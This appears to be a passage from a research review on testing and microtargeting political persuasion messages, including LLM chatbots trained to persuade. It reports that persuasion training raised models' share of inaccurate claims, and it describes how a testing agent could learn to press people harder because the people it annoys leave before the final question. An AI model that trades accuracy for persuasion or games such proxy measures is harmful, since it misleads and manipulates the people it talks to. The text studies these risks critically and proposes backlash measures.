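Each extra characteristic also leaves fewer people to learn from. Suppose 10,000 people each watch one of 20 adverts, so that 500 people see each advert. Splitting them evenly between two parties leaves 250 people per advert in each party, and the margin of error on their average response is about 2 points if answers have a standard deviation of 15. Four characteristics with two values each make 16 combinations, which leaves about 31 people per advert in each combination and a margin of error of about 5 points. Researchers can reduce this problem by assuming that the characteristics affect responses independently,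 but they will then miss any argument that suits only a particular combination.

More data about each person can help in other settings. In *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, researchers matched messages about energy to people choosing light bulbs. Compared with the best single message, using 20 characteristics lowered the average energy intensity of the chosen bulbs from 1.88 to 1.84, while using ten lowered it only from 1.87 to 1.86. Perhaps more of those characteristics were relevant to the choice of message.

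#### Tested matches and guessed matches

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring. They had GPT-4 write messages to fit people's profiles without first testing which messages worked on whom. Gilbert + Tobin add that messages written for the wrong profile were only half as effective as the best untailored one.

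The contrast with Tappin's experiment suggests that a profile helps more when the persuader has already seen how similar people reacted. The two studies also differed in their issues and formats, so this is only a plausible explanation. Researchers could test it directly by giving a chatbot the same profiles with and without the results of earlier message tests.

In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) also tested messages before targeting them. About 1,500 people each watched one of five adverts against Joe Biden, and a model used their responses to choose adverts for some of another 900. Targeting raised the share with an unfavourable view of Biden by 8.7 percentage points among voters not aligned with a party, but had a negligible effect among partisans. Jacobs-Harukawa compared targeting with a random choice of advert, so some or all of the gain could have come from avoiding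 weak adverts. The estimate for unaligned voters is also imprecise because there were only 586 of them.

### Cheaper ways of testing and what they miss

| Way of testing | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed experiment | A large sample, much of which sees weak messages | Anything that happens after the last question |
| Adaptive allocation | Careful records of how each person was assigned | Slow effects, and small audiences that liked an abandoned message |
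| Archive of past tests | Very little for those with access | How people react to new issues and new arguments |
| Simulated respondents | Almost nothing per answer | Any reaction the simulation gets wrong |

Adaptive allocation means showing the messages that are doing well to more people as results come in. This can keep a campaign from testing a poor frame on thousands of people. But a good frame that does badly at first by chance may then be shown to too few people for its results to recover, and a news story halfway through can make later messages look better or worse than earlier ones. Researchers can correct for some of this if they know each person's chance of receiving each message. Swayable did not save those chances, so in 11 experiments where it had added or removed an advert partway through, Hewitt and colleagues had to discard all data collected after the change.

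Adaptive allocation also depends on quick results, because an algorithm that has to choose the next message in a few seconds cannot use a measure of lasting effect that takes a month to collect.

An archive is a cheap substitute for new tests only if its results still apply. Hewitt and colleagues found that adverts that did better in one test tended to do better again when retested six months later, but that what worked was much less consistent from one election to another. With chatbots, the company behind a model can also change it at any time. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than an August 2024 version. That difference is about eight times the gain from personal information, so a campaign would have to repeat its tests after an update.

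Researchers simulated audiences before language models existed. Madsen and Pilditch (2018), in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, simulated voters who changed their beliefs according to set rules. In the simulation, targeted campaigns could gain by concentrating on voters who already liked the candidate. Because this result follows from the rules, it shows how targeting could work rather than how real voters would respond.

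A persuader could now ask a language model to play thousands of voters with different values. This could be a cheap way to discard arguments that are confusing or obviously offensive. Using the model to choose which values to appeal to is riskier, because it may repeat the stereotype that conservatives respond best to appeals to purity. The simulation also would not produce real backlash, such as cancelled subscriptions or complaints to journalists. The persuader would still need to test the messages on real people to check whether the simulation ranked them correctly.

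One reason testing matters more with an AI is that a model can write another version of a message for almost nothing, so most of the cost lies in finding out which version works. By contrast, practitioners told Hewitt and colleagues that producing an advert costs about $15,000, as much as testing one on 6,000 people. In the researchers' simulations, campaigns did best when they spent 10–13% of their media budget on experiments. Testing brought 15,197 extra votes to a campaign with $5 million and only 1,581 to one with $1 million. The richer campaign gained almost ten times as many votes with five times the money because it could afford more tests and show the winning advert to more people.

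### Training a model on what persuades people

A developer can also use people's reactions to train the model itself, rather than to choose between finished messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%. The average gain was 2.32 points for two open models, which had moved opinion by 7.3 points without the training, and 0.63 points for commercial models. The training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an organisation would not need the largest models to benefit.

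The training that made the open models more persuasive also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the two versions, so nobody outside the company can say whether one change caused the other.

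Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a persuader combined the most effective model, instructions, training and personal information.

| Outcome | Average version | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Opinion change, people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
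| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

By these figures, the average number of inaccurate claims per conversation rises from about one to nearly seven. The earlier test with fabricated information suggests that these falsehoods are probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. A developer who scores a model only on opinion change has no reason to notice them, but could also score accuracy, perhaps with little loss of persuasion.

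Later work supports the idea that training can help, though further training may add little. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Most participants read texts that language models had written and tailored to them, while a control group read neutral texts. One stage of persuasion training increased a small model's effect by 0.30 SD, and a further stage added only 0.03 SD. The training effects also depended on readers' prior views.

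The groups averaged 167 people, so each comparison had a margin of error of about ±0.2 SD, and the study could have missed a modest benefit from the further stage. The kind of training that helped here made no measurable difference to persuasion in the 2025 experiments, so developers cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

### How a testing loop can mislead

An agent that learns from test results will improve at whatever the test measures, which may not be what its operator wants.

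Persuasiveness ratings are the easiest outcome to collect. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that matching adverts to personality would persuade an additional 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw them. But the study counts people as persuaded if they rate the advert above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale, and a reader can find an advert persuasive without changing her vote. Even real opinion change may be the wrong target for a campaign that wants action, because in the petition experiments the chatbots that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures.

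Online shops have an easier task. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook gets good feedback on whether people bought a product and can use it to keep improving its targeting. A campaign rarely learns how an individual voted, so its agent has to learn from something easier to observe.

Timing causes a similar problem, because the message with the largest immediate effect can fall behind later if messages fade at different rates. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Suppose one message moves opinion by 10 points and keeps a fifth of its effect after a month, while another moves it by 8 points and keeps half. The first wins an immediate test, but a month later its effect is 2 points and the second's is 4. Hewitt and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how much messages differ in how fast they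 fade.

An average can also hide people whose views a message has pushed the other way. Suppose a gentle message moves everyone 4 points towards the policy, while a forceful one moves nine in ten people 6 points towards it and the rest 10 points away. The forceful message has the higher average gain, at 4.4 points. If the people it annoyed leave before the final question, the measured gain rises to 6 points. The agent would then learn to be more forceful because it had annoyed some people enough to make them leave.

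### Measuring backlash during a test

Researchers can detect some of this damage if they plan for it. For each measure below, they need to compare people who talked to the tailored agent with people who had a neutral conversation and with people who received the best untailored message.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in subgroups chosen in advance | People whose opinions move away from the policy | Each subgroup needs a large sample |
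| Exits, and the message after which they happened | People who respond to pressure by leaving | Some people leave because they are busy |
| Complaints and requests to stop | Strong anger | Most annoyed people never complain |
| Trust in the agent and its operator | Backlash against the source | Answers may change once people learn who ran the test |
| Use weeks or months later | Lasting loss of goodwill | Payments or a lack of alternatives can keep annoyed people using it |

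Measuring only a message's average effect could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that it has no effect. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticizes research on digital campaigns for this, citing a large field experiment in which an advertising campaign had no average effect but affected some groups differently from others.

The number of people who leave early should be the easiest thing to measure, but companies do not always keep the data. In most of its surveys, Swayable kept no record of people who saw an advert and then left without answering. Its engineers could reconstruct the records for 22 of the 2020 experiments. In these, about 4% of people left after seeing a video, and only one experiment showed a clear effect of the advert on how many left. This is reassuring about short adverts, but a conversation that keeps pressing someone to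 agree gives them more reasons to leave.

Detecting rare reactions also takes large samples. By the same formula, detecting a rise in exits from 4% to 5% takes about 6,900 people per group, and detecting a fall in trust of 0.1 SD takes 1,600 per group. A test with 450 people per message might be large enough to identify the more persuasive message but too small to detect a loss of trust in the agent.

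Some effects may reach beyond the agent and its operator. Zarouali and Schreurs (2026), in *From informed to overwhelmed*, tracked whether people's interest in politics changed over time when they encountered more microtargeting, and found no significant link. An operator would have little reason to check for such an effect, since a loss of interest in politics would not appear in its results.

Before testing, the researchers should decide how much backlash would make them reject a message, however persuasive it is. Otherwise, once they find a persuasive message, they will be tempted to explain away complaints about it. They also need to measure some participants' trust after telling them the agent's purpose and how it used their data. The Zurich researchers saw no sign of trouble on Reddit until they disclosed their experiment.

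### Testing on people who have not agreed

Paid survey participants know they are in a study and can refuse to take part, but a voter who answers a campaign's text message may not know that the campaign is comparing several versions of its argument. A test with 180,000 such voters is itself a large persuasion campaign, and some of them will receive messages that the researchers suspect may mislead or anger them.

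Adaptive allocation makes the conflict of interest clearer. In a medical trial, it assigns more patients to the treatment that seems to help them most, whereas in a persuasion test it assigns more people to the message that works best for the persuader. Participants in a persuasion test gain nothing from this unless the policy being promoted happens to be good for them.

Full disclosure before each conversation would respect people's choice but could change the result, because warning people that a chatbot may have an agenda can roughly halve its persuasive effect. As a compromise, researchers could recruit people who agree to encounter persuasion at some point over several weeks, without telling them when or on what subject. Velez and colleagues used a similar design. Researchers can also limit the arguments to accurate claims, let people leave without losing their payment, and explain afterwards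 what the agent argued and which personal data it used.

People who agree to take part in such a test are probably more tolerant of persuasion than those who refuse, so the test is likely to underestimate how many people would resent the agent in ordinary use.
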